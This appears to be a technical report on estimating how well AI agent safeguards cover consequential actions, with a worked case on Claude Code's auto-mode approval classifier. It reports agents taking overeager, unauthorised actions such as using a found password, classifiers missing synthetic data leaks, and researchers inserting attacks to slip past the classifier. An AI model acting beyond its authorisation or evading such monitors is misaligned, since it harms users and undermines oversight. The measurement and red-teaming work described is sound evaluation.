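METR has twice measured how results change when people review work that a program has already marked. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged none of them ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, and the staff estimated these would take 26 minutes on average to fix. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting, but one of the four also had a fault in its main function.

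METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was larger and used independent reviewers. Four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best available, so the gap may have changed. METR notes that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can revise their work after a review.

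Both studies used only tasks that already had tests, so they compare two ways of marking gradeable work and can't show how agents perform on ungradeable work. They also don't measure safeguards. METR warns that tasks with many tests may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. For the invented company, the gap is a reason for caution about the 46 points from gradeable work, which depend on people agreeing with the program's marks.

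### When the graders disagree

The maintainers were quite inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which would turn a 34% acceptance rate into a score of 50%. Because the 68% comes from only 47 cases, it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's error bars don't include.

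Graders agree more often when the questions are narrower. The two bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study agreed on 92.1% of criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Li drew on 84 records of agents using websites, and two experts agreed on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.78).

The invented company can include disagreement in its error range by having two people grade all 200 actions independently. Suppose they agree on 184 (92%), grading 129 as successes and 55 as misses. A third person grades the 16 disputed actions and calls 8 of them successes, which gives the 137 used earlier. Corrected coverage of ungradeable work would be 65.5% if all 16 were counted as misses and 73.5% if all were counted as successes. Total coverage would then be between 78.75% and 82.75%.

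Sampling error adds a 95% margin of about 3.4 points when the two-phase estimate is combined with the existing tests, so the full range is roughly 75% to 86%. Grading more actions would shrink the margin but not the 4-point gap between the harshest and most generous readings. To narrow that gap, the company would have to give the graders a clearer definition or more context.

This range covers only the cases where the graders disagree. Two graders who don't know that the sales team had already withdrawn the offer by telephone might both approve the price email. The company can look for such shared errors by asking the employee responsible for the account to review a few cases on which the graders agreed.

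## Setting limits on the remaining error and testing the corrected estimate

Some companies can't let anyone read their users' correspondence, so they have no human grades for work that can't be graded automatically. If the invented company had this restriction, it would know that its safeguard covers 92% of consequential actions in gradeable work, but it wouldn't know the coverage in the other half. It could still calculate upper and lower bounds on total coverage.

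### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has studied since 1989 what can be learned from data with missing outcomes. His simplest method fills in the missing outcomes twice, once with the worst possible values and once with the best:

lowest coverage = 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0 = 46%

highest coverage = 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1 = 96%

The range is 50 points wide because half of the actions are ungraded. Since the test suite reported 93%, inflation could be anywhere from −3 to 47 points.

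Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which persist at any sample size. Leaving half the tasks ungraded creates an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, combine both kinds of error into one figure for pollsters who must publish a single estimate. The midpoint of the range, here 71%, is the safest single estimate because it minimizes the largest possible error. Its total margin of error is ½√(g²/n + (1 − g)²), where g is the share of tasks graded and n is the number of graded results. This gives 25.1 percentage points with 200 results and 25.0 with 20,000.

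The ends of the range are also estimates. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses a standard method that extends each end by its own margin of error. Applying it would widen the company's range to about 44% to 98%. Doubts about g matter more because, given the labellers' disagreements, g could be as low as 0.43, and the range would then be 40% to 97% even before sampling error.

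Critics object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar approach for surveys in 1954, later dismissed it for this reason. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme example from a 2024 US election poll. Among those who answered, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. Without assumptions about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest account of what the data can establish, and that researchers should narrow it only with assumptions they can justify.

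The bounds are much more useful when little data is missing. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) applies them only to the part of a population that has no comparable data. Suppose people grade a sample of the company's work that can't be graded automatically, but users withhold a fifth of the office actions, or 7% of all consequential actions. If coverage is 80% for the software part of that work and 69% for the office actions that users release, the known part contributes 46 + 12 + 19.3 = 77.3 points. The withheld actions can add between 0 and 7 points, so total coverage lies between 77.3% and 84.3%, before sampling error.

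### Limiting the gap by assumption

Without human grades, the company can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the gap between graded and ungraded work. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. If coverage of ungraded work is 0 to 30 percentage points lower than the 92% for graded work, it lies between 62% and 92%. Total coverage is then between 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 77% and 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 92%.

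The limit of 0 can be challenged because a safeguard may do better on ungradeable work, for example if it requires approval before every outgoing message. The company could defend the limit by showing that its safeguard has no such rule.

The 30-point limit is harder to defend for a classifier that reads the user's request. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, adding a statement of scope cut permission checkers' wrong approvals by at least 41 points. If ungradeable requests are usually vague, a gap above 30 points is plausible. The experiment is less relevant to a prompt that appears whenever the agent uses a certain tool, because the wording of the request doesn't affect whether the prompt appears.

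Past results can also support a limit if conditions have stayed similar. Pollsters can compare old polls with election results, but a developer has to create the equivalent by grading some real actions. Even a small random sample helps. If people graded 50 actions that can't be graded automatically and found that the safeguard had caught 35, the estimated coverage of that work would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Total coverage would then lie between about 75% and 87%. That range is based on graded actions and is slightly narrower than the one from the 0-to-30 assumption.

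Reweighting by subject assumes that this gap is zero within software and within office work. If the company instead assumes only that the gap within each subject is between 0 and 30 percentage points, total coverage lies between 75% and the reweighted estimate of 90%. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that assumptions of this kind become more believable as researchers record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski reply that this has no general basis, since adding a variable can make a valid assumption false. Finer categories therefore don't guarantee that the gap within them is close to zero.

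In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He also notes that the existing data can never refute an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes. A developer should therefore publish the worst-case range next to the narrower one, so that readers who reject the assumption still have a range they can accept.

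### Finding the tipping point

Instead of defending one limit, a developer can try several gaps and see how the result changes. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) calls this method delta adjustment. For the invented company, it gives:

| Assumed gap | Coverage of ungraded work | Total coverage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 92% | 92% | 1 point |
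| 10 points | 82% | 87% | 6 points |
| 14 points | 78% | 85% | 8 points |
| 20 points | 72% | 82% | 11 points |
| 30 points | 62% | 77% | 16 points |

Suppose the company wants to claim that its safeguard covers at least 85% of consequential actions. The tipping point is the smallest gap at which the conclusion changes:

tipping point = (coverage of graded work − target) / share of ungraded work = (0.92 − 0.85) / 0.5 = 0.14

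The claim holds only if the safeguard covers at least 78% of ungraded actions, which is 14 percentage points below its coverage of graded actions. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) suggests this kind of analysis for researchers who can't specify the gap but have a sense of which gaps would be implausible. *Remiod* (2022), which describes software for analysing medical trials, considers a result robust if the tipping point is large and clinically implausible.

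A gap of 14 points is plausible, since coverage differs by 10 points between software and office work that a program can grade. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) warns against interpreting a tipping point in isolation, and recommends first comparing the patients who left a trial with those who stayed. The same comparison for the company shows that office work makes up 70% of its ungraded actions but only 30% of its graded ones. Even if gradeability made no difference within each subject, coverage of ungraded work would be 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 88%. The difference in subjects therefore accounts for 4 of the 14 points, and a further gap of 10 points within each subject would make the claim false.

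Sampling error can also move the tipping point. If coverage of graded work were really 88%, which is within its margin of error, a gap of only 6 points would lower total coverage to 85%. Based on the human grades in the previous section, coverage of ungraded work is about 70%, well below the required 78%, so a company with those grades should not make the claim.

### Testing the correction

A developer can test a correction by hiding some results that a program has graded, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the prediction with the actual results. Suppose that in the company's 200 tests, the safeguard caught 96 of 100 deletions, 56 of 60 permission changes, and 34 of 40 invoice payments. If the company hides the permission changes and predicts their coverage from the deletions, it expects 96% and finds 93%. If it hides the payments, it has no other office results, so it has to use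 the combined software coverage of 95% as its prediction, and it finds 85%.

The 10-point error could be due to chance, because with only 40 payments its margin of error is about 12 points. The company would need more office tests to be sure that results transfer poorly from software to office work.

The best results to hide are from the gradeable tasks most like ungradeable work, such as those whose requests don't state what the agent may touch. A correction that can't predict these results is unlikely to work for the price email. Predicting them correctly would be weaker evidence that the correction does work there, because a program can still grade every hidden task.

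One successful test is also not enough, because a correction may work for one kind of change and fail for another. In their music-streaming experiment, Leest and colleagues tested reweighting alongside a second correction, which assumes that the data recording has changed but the users haven't. When the recording broke, the second correction had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 without any correction. When the mix of users changed, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.12 without any correction. When both changes happened at once, making no correction worked better than either method.

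The most direct test is to compare the corrected figure with a fresh sample of real actions. The company should write down its estimate, 80.75%, before anyone grades the new sample. It should then draw 200 consequential actions at random from all kinds of work and have them graded by people who didn't grade the earlier ones. If they find that the safeguard acted as intended on 163, or 81.5%, that result agrees with the corrected estimate and is hard to reconcile with the 90% from reweighting alone. Because both figures are uncertain, the test could still miss an error of up to about 6 points. If the new graders use the same flawed definition as the old ones, both figures will share the flaw.

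The company should also check whether its conclusion depends on the categories it chose. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimated how exposure to AI relates to employment, using exposure ratings from four language models. Allowing for differences between the models, the estimates for employment were all negative, ranging from −0.39 to −0.19 percentage points. Those for participation in the labour force ranged from −0.05 to +0.09, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

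Agreement between category schemes can also be misleading. The company's suite gives estimates of 93% with no categories, 90% when weighted by subject, and 92% when weighted by type of action using only the types it tested. All three are far above the true 80.75% because none of the schemes adds results from ungradeable work.

### Why incident counts can't validate coverage

A low number of reported incidents does not prove that a company's safeguard works. The number of reports depends on how many consequential actions the agent takes, how many the safeguard misses, how many of those do harm, and how often someone notices and reports the harm, so very different levels of coverage can produce the same number of reports.

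The invented company's agent takes 3,000 consequential actions a month, and the safeguard misses about 580 of them. At the harm rates assumed earlier (2% of misses in gradeable work and 6% in ungradeable work), about 30 of these misses do harm. If the suite's 93% coverage estimate were right and 2% of all misses did harm, the company would expect 210 misses and about 4 harms. If users reported only one harm in seven, the company would receive about 4 reports and might conclude that the 93% was correct.

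Harm may go unnoticed when agents produce more than people can read. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents. Better monitoring could raise the number of reported incidents even while the safeguard improves.

Incident reports are still useful for finding gaps. One confirmed miss disproves a claim of complete coverage, and a report about a kind of action missing from the suite shows where to add tests. But estimating coverage also requires knowing how many consequential actions the safeguard handled correctly.

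### How estimates age

A correct estimate can become outdated when people start using the agent for different work. According to Anthropic, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. On the API, by contrast, the ten most common tasks rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend in one product applies to another.

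Some of these changes may be temporary. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday, but only 5 where schools were in session. Super Bowl advertisements also brought in many first-time users during the sample week. Other changes could matter more for safeguards. On the API, the shares of automated sales outreach and of automated trading and market operations each at least doubled in three months. Both can involve consequential actions, though Anthropic's examples include drafting emails and proposing investments, which have no lasting effect until someone acts on them.

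Changes in how Claude's work is classified can look like changes in how Claude is used. Anthropic's February figure for computing work is based on newer occupational codes than the figures in earlier editions, so they aren't strictly comparable. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) expects the classification of Claude's work to "remain a moving target".

Suppose ungradeable office work grows from 35% to 45% of the invented company's consequential actions, while gradeable software work shrinks from 35% to 25%. Total coverage falls from 80.75% to 77.75%, although the safeguard hasn't changed. Coverage measured on the suite is still 93%, so inflation rises to 15.25 percentage points.

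### Rules to fix in advance

As with the definition of coverage, a developer should fix the rules for strata and updates before seeing the results. In *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) describe rules they used in more than 40 experiments at the social media company ShareChat. They set the boundaries between strata using data from before each experiment and froze them before seeing any outcomes. When they tried other boundaries, they reached the same decision in 95% of experiments. They also monitored the strata for changes in size and showed the original and corrected results side by side.

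They rejected results if any stratum had fewer than 50 users. The invented company's 40 office results would fail this rule. The number 50 comes from experiments on revenue, though, and a safeguard developer can calculate a more suitable minimum:

minimum results = W² × c × (1 − c) / s²

Here W is the stratum's real share, c is its expected coverage, and s is the largest standard error the developer will accept in the stratum's contribution to the total. If office work has a share of one half, expected coverage is 85%, and the limit is 2 percentage points, the developer needs 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0004 = 80 results. Severe actions need their own minimum, because a stratum with a tiny share could meet the limit with almost no tests.

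The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger a new estimate. One trigger can be the distance D between the old and new mixes of work. A change in mix can move the total by at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest coverage. For the invented company, that gap is 30 points. If the company will tolerate a change of 2 points, it should make a new estimate when D exceeds 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07.

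The samples must be large enough that chance alone rarely sets off this trigger. With four categories and 200 actions in each sample, chance would produce an average distance of about 0.07, so the company would often get false alarms. With 1,000 actions in each sample, that average would fall to about 0.03.

The distance doesn't reveal changes in coverage within a category. Leest and colleagues note that the size of a shift in the data doesn't determine its effect on a model's performance. The company should therefore also make a new estimate after any major change to the agent, its tools or the safeguard, and whenever an untested kind of action exceeds an agreed share of real use, such as 2%. Otherwise, letting the estimate expire after three months seems reasonable, given how much Claude's use changed in that time.

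### What a report should state

Another person should be able to recompute the estimate without access to private messages. Counts are usually enough, as in this report for the invented company:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All consequential actions the agent proposed in one named month with the safeguard on; company tests excluded |
| Definition of success | An approval prompt appears before the action and shows what is at stake |
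| Versions | Agent, safeguard, test suite, grading programs and model judge, with dates |
| Candidate tasks | 600, of which 300 were ungradeable and 60 were gradeable but rejected |
| Gradeability labels | Of 100 tasks: 43 gradeable, 43 ungradeable, 14 disputed |
| Test results | Software: 152 of 160 actions caught; office: 34 of 40; another 40 tasks produced no consequential action |
| Real shares | Gradeable software 35%, ungradeable software 15%, gradeable office 15%, ungradeable office 35%; about 1,000 labelled actions, with their chances of selection |
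| Model's grades | 1,600 successes in 2,000 ungradeable actions |
| Human comparison | Of 200 ungradeable actions: 137 successes according to people and 158 according to the model; they disagreed on 29, and the two human graders disagreed on 16 |
| Missing cases | Number withheld or too sensitive to grade, by kind of work |
| Coverage | Suite 93%; reweighted 90%; corrected 80.75%, with a range of 75% to 86% |
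| Limits without human grades | Worst case 46% to 96%; with a gap of 0 to 30 points, 77% to 92%; tipping point for 85% coverage, a gap of 14 points |
| Rules | Strata, minimum sizes, triggers and expiry date, with the date on which the company fixed them |

A reader can use these entries to check the main result:

0.35 × 152/160 + 0.15 × 34/40 + 0.50 × (1,600/2,000 − (158 − 137)/200) = 0.8075

A reader who doubts one of the inputs can replace it. For example, if ungradeable work made up 60% of consequential actions instead of 50%, and the mix of subjects within gradeable and ungradeable work stayed the same, the estimate would be 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.695 = 78.5%.

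## A worked case: Claude Code's approval classifier measured on different sets of actions

In auto mode, Claude Code submits the agent's actions to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. The miss rates Anthropic has published for the classifier range from 5.7% to 17% across several sets of actions. Gradeability is one possible reason for the spread, but the sets also differ in several other ways.

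### What the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when someone opens an interactive session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Claude Code first checks each action against the user's own rules, which can allow it, block it or require a prompt. It then approves read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder, which a programmer can review and reverse. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests.

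The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but usually not the results of those calls. It judges whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. Some blocks, such as the one on leaking data, apply regardless of what the user wants. According to Anthropic's settings guide, users can lift most of the others by naming the exact action. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises Claude to overwrite the branch's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

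Organisations can list the storage and services they trust and add or replace rules, so the same version may behave differently at two companies. The miss rates below are for the classifier alone, not the whole product.

### The first results

Anthropic published its first results for the classifier in March 2026, when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. They include miss rates on overeager actions and synthetic data leaks, and a false alarm rate measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would have approved, for example by using a password it happened to find.

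| Set of actions | Error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better than the usual margin of error for small samples and rare events. The first interval assumes that 17% means 9 of the 52.

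The classifier has two stages: a fast filter checks every action and is instructed to block when in doubt, then a slower stage reasons step by step about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, which would make the product tiresome to use. Adding the second stage cut this rate to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on data leaks. Most of the misses in each set were therefore actions that the filter had caught and the second stage released.

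The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since 3 of 52 actions would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, so 17% may not mean exactly 9 misses either. The interval would still be about as wide, because repeated runs add no new actions.

Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody then has to capture and label it. An action that looked routine to the employee and caused no visible trouble would not have entered the set. If the classifier tends to overlook the same actions that people do, its true miss rate on overeager actions is higher than 17%.

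Anthropic also used these actions to tune the filter and to compare options for what the classifier reads, which may make the result look better than it should. The interval of 9% to 30% accounts for chance but not for the tuning or how Anthropic found the actions.

The 10,000 real calls are much closer to ordinary use, but they give only a false alarm rate. The number of blocks in real use doesn't measure coverage either. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a denial, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a denial even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

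### Planted commands and human testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a comparison with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

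The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
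| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which supports the suspicion that a test set built from dangers people noticed overstates the classifier's coverage. Adding a second check by these testers would have blocked only 6 more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 943.

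Auto mode's miss rate was 11%, with an interval of 9% to 13% if all 1,053 commands were different. If the study used only 30 different commands and the classifier gave the same verdict each time it saw a given command, its effective sample size would be 30, and the margin of error would be about 11 points instead of 2.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers working on their own code, because they had nothing of their own to lose. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe actions, so that figure doesn't measure carelessness either. The study's evidence on session length is more informative. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Long sessions might weaken other safeguards, but they apparently didn't weaken auto mode.

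Anthropic's August article reports the 89% without a false alarm rate. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so a reader can't tell how much of any improvement since March came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking more actions overall.

The article also reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The result is of little use for estimating the classifier's coverage, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

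### Harm in flagged sessions

The August article includes one comparison from real use. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity, and company-wide, irreversible harm scored 10. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

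These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and each mode has 63 flagged sessions with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if the systems flag sessions with blocked attempts, since auto mode would then have many flagged sessions in which nothing went wrong. If the systems instead flag relatively few harmless auto mode sessions, the comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

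The sets of actions also differ because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting as a research preview, and it didn't become the default until August, so the people using it in May and June had generally chosen it. Anthropic advised against relying on it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so users who followed that advice kept their most dangerous work in manual mode.

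A difference in the work done in the two modes could produce the whole gap. Suppose that, in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions contain serious unrequested harm. If work on live systems made up 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode ones, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

Other differences could favour manual approval in the comparison. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more opportunities for harm, so auto mode's advantage may be greater per action than per session. The manual group may also be missing the most impatient users, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks off.

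The grading may also have made manual approval look worse than it was. A user who reads a prompt and knowingly approves a deletion has consented to it, even if they didn't explicitly request it, but the model grader may have counted such deletions as unrequested harm.

Anthropic could have avoided the bias from users choosing their own mode by making auto mode the default for a random half of accounts in August. It could then have compared the two halves, keeping users who switched back in their original group. To avoid the bias from grading only flagged sessions, it would also need to grade a sample of unflagged ones and report harms per 1,000 sessions, whether flagged or not.

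### Why the miss rates differ

Outside researchers have measured still other miss rates using deliberately difficult tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference from Anthropic's 17% as the result of a different workload, not a contradiction.

The simplest explanation for the gap between 17% and 5.7% is that the two sets of actions involve different kinds of danger. Anthropic published both figures together for the same two-stage classifier, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 24 percentage points. Sending secrets to a stranger is suspicious whatever the user wanted, but whether an action is overeager depends on what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said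 authorised the action.

By contrast, the true rates behind the 17% and the 11% for planted commands may be the same, because 11% lies inside the interval for the 17%. If they do differ, one reason may be that a planted command doesn't arise from the user's task, so the classifier is less likely to mistake it for something the user requested.

The classifier also changed between March and August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from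 12% to 7%. Because both versions faced the same attacks, this drop is due to the change of version. The drop is nearly as large as the difference between 17% and 11%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic.

The classifier's default model has also changed, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and users can now choose another. Outside tests don't always use the default. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares several approval systems, tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model, so its figures for auto mode describe Anthropic's rules combined with a different model from the one most users have.

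Differences between users are harder to measure. The 52 overeager actions came from Anthropic's employees, who may give Claude brief instructions that a colleague would understand but a classifier wouldn't. The paid testers worked in a project set up for the study. The way Anthropic collects real cases has probably changed too, because auto mode is now the default for its own staff, who see fewer prompts and so have fewer chances to refuse an overeager action. A new set collected in the same way would contain fewer dangerous actions that employees refused and more that later reviews found.

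Labelling errors could also change the miss rate for overeager actions substantially, because the set is so small. If users had authorised 4 of the 9 actions counted as misses, the miss rate would be 5 out of 48, or about 10%. This is less of a problem for the synthetic leaks and the planted commands, which were designed to be dangerous.

Because the sets are labelled differently, they also differ in how easily a program can grade them. A program can use an answer key to grade a planted command or a synthetic leak, but a person has to judge whether "clean up the PR" (a request about a proposed code change) covers overwriting a branch. The classifier did worst on the set that needs the most judgment, as we would expect if gradeable tasks overstate coverage. But the sets also differ in the kind of danger, the source of the actions and the reliability of the labels, which could also explain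 the result. All three sets come from programming, so none of them shows how the classifier would handle the email about last year's price.

### An invented mix

A reader might try to combine the two miss rates from March by reweighting. Suppose that 90% of the dangerous actions in real use were overeager and 10% were attempts to leak data:

0.90 × 17% + 0.10 × 5.7% = 15.9%

The opposite mix would give 6.8%. Sampling error in the overeager set alone would give the 15.9% figure a range of about 9% to 27%.

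The 15.9% isn't an estimate of real use, and better sampling of the same two sets wouldn't make it one. The 90/10 split is invented, because Anthropic hasn't published how often each danger occurs. The weights also leave out other dangers, including the honest mistakes that Anthropic lists, in which the agent thinks a shared resource is only for testing. The two sets aren't random samples of the dangers they represent, either. Many of the synthetic leaks use obfuscation, which an agent that leaks data by accident has no reason to use, and the overeager actions are ones that somebody noticed. Both rates also describe a version of the classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. The worst-case bounds from the previous section would apply to the real actions that neither set represents, and nobody outside Anthropic can say what share that is.

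### A study that would isolate gradeability

The classifier's input never includes the grading program or its answer key. Gradeability can therefore affect its decisions only through traits that tend to accompany it, such as a clearer request or fewer facts missing from the input. A useful study would examine these traits separately while keeping the kind of danger, the classifier version, the users and the labelling the same.

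*Same Action, Different Justification* uses a similar design to study authorisation. Its benchmark pairs cases in which an agent arrives at the same action but has permission in only one. Three model judges that saw only the action's tool, target and parameters could tell the paired cases apart when the user's intent was visible, but scored near zero when permission depended on what someone had delegated to the agent. Because both cases in a pair involve the same action, its danger can't explain the difference.

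To study gradeability, researchers could start with a real ungradeable action that the user hadn't authorised and write two gradeable versions of it. Suppose an agent is about to publish release notes that mention an unannounced product:

| Version | Request | How to tell that the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradeable | "Write and publish the release notes" | Someone who knows the company's plans judges the text |
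| Gradeable, clear request | "Publish the approved notes without changes" | A program compares the text with the approved file |
| Gradeable, vague request | "Publish the release notes" | The same program compares it with the same file |

The agent proposes the same text in all three cases. Comparing the first two versions shows how much the classifier benefits from gradeable tasks as people usually write them. Comparing the two gradeable versions shows how much of that benefit comes from the clarity of the request.

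Every set of three should have an authorised counterpart, in which the company has already announced the product and the approved file mentions it. Otherwise a classifier that blocks all release notes would score well. The researchers should also rewrite the real request in their own words, so that all three versions are equally tidy. If only the gradeable versions were invented, the study would partly be comparing real text with invented text.

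The researchers should test all the cases on one version of the classifier, with the same model and organisational settings, and exclude cases from any set Anthropic has used for tuning. They can replay the proposed actions without running them, and should place each one after the same number of earlier messages.

People should label all three versions, even though a program could mark two of them, because a gap between a program's marks and human judgments could come from the difference in marking method. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code, is a model for this. Two annotators independently labelled 180 items without seeing an automatic classifier's answers, and the classifier's overall figure was well above what their labels supported.

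If the annotators can't agree on whether the user authorised an action, the researchers should report the case separately instead of dropping it. Most of these cases will be in the ungradeable versions, so dropping them would leave only the ungradeable work that most resembles gradeable work.

Suppose the researchers build 200 sets, and the classifier misses 32 of the ungradeable actions and 12 of the gradeable ones with clear requests. In 30 sets it misses only the ungradeable action, in 10 only the gradeable one, and in 2 both. The miss rates differ by d = (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. For n matched pairs, of which b and c are the two kinds in which only one action is missed, the standard error is:

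√(((b + c)/n − d²) / n) = √((40/200 − 0.10²) / 200) = 0.031

The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. With only 52 sets and the same proportions, the margin would be about 12 points, and the study couldn't rule out a gap of zero. Anthropic would therefore need roughly four times as many real cases as it had in March. It should draw them from a random sample of the actions its classifier reviews, including those it allowed, as well as from refusals and flags.

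If the classifier also missed 26 of the 200 gradeable actions with vague requests, the clarity of requests would account for 7 of the 10 points, and Anthropic could remove most of this gap from its tests by adding gradeable tasks with vague requests. If it missed only 13 of them, clarity would account for almost none of the gap, and Anthropic would have to keep paying people to grade work that can't be graded automatically.
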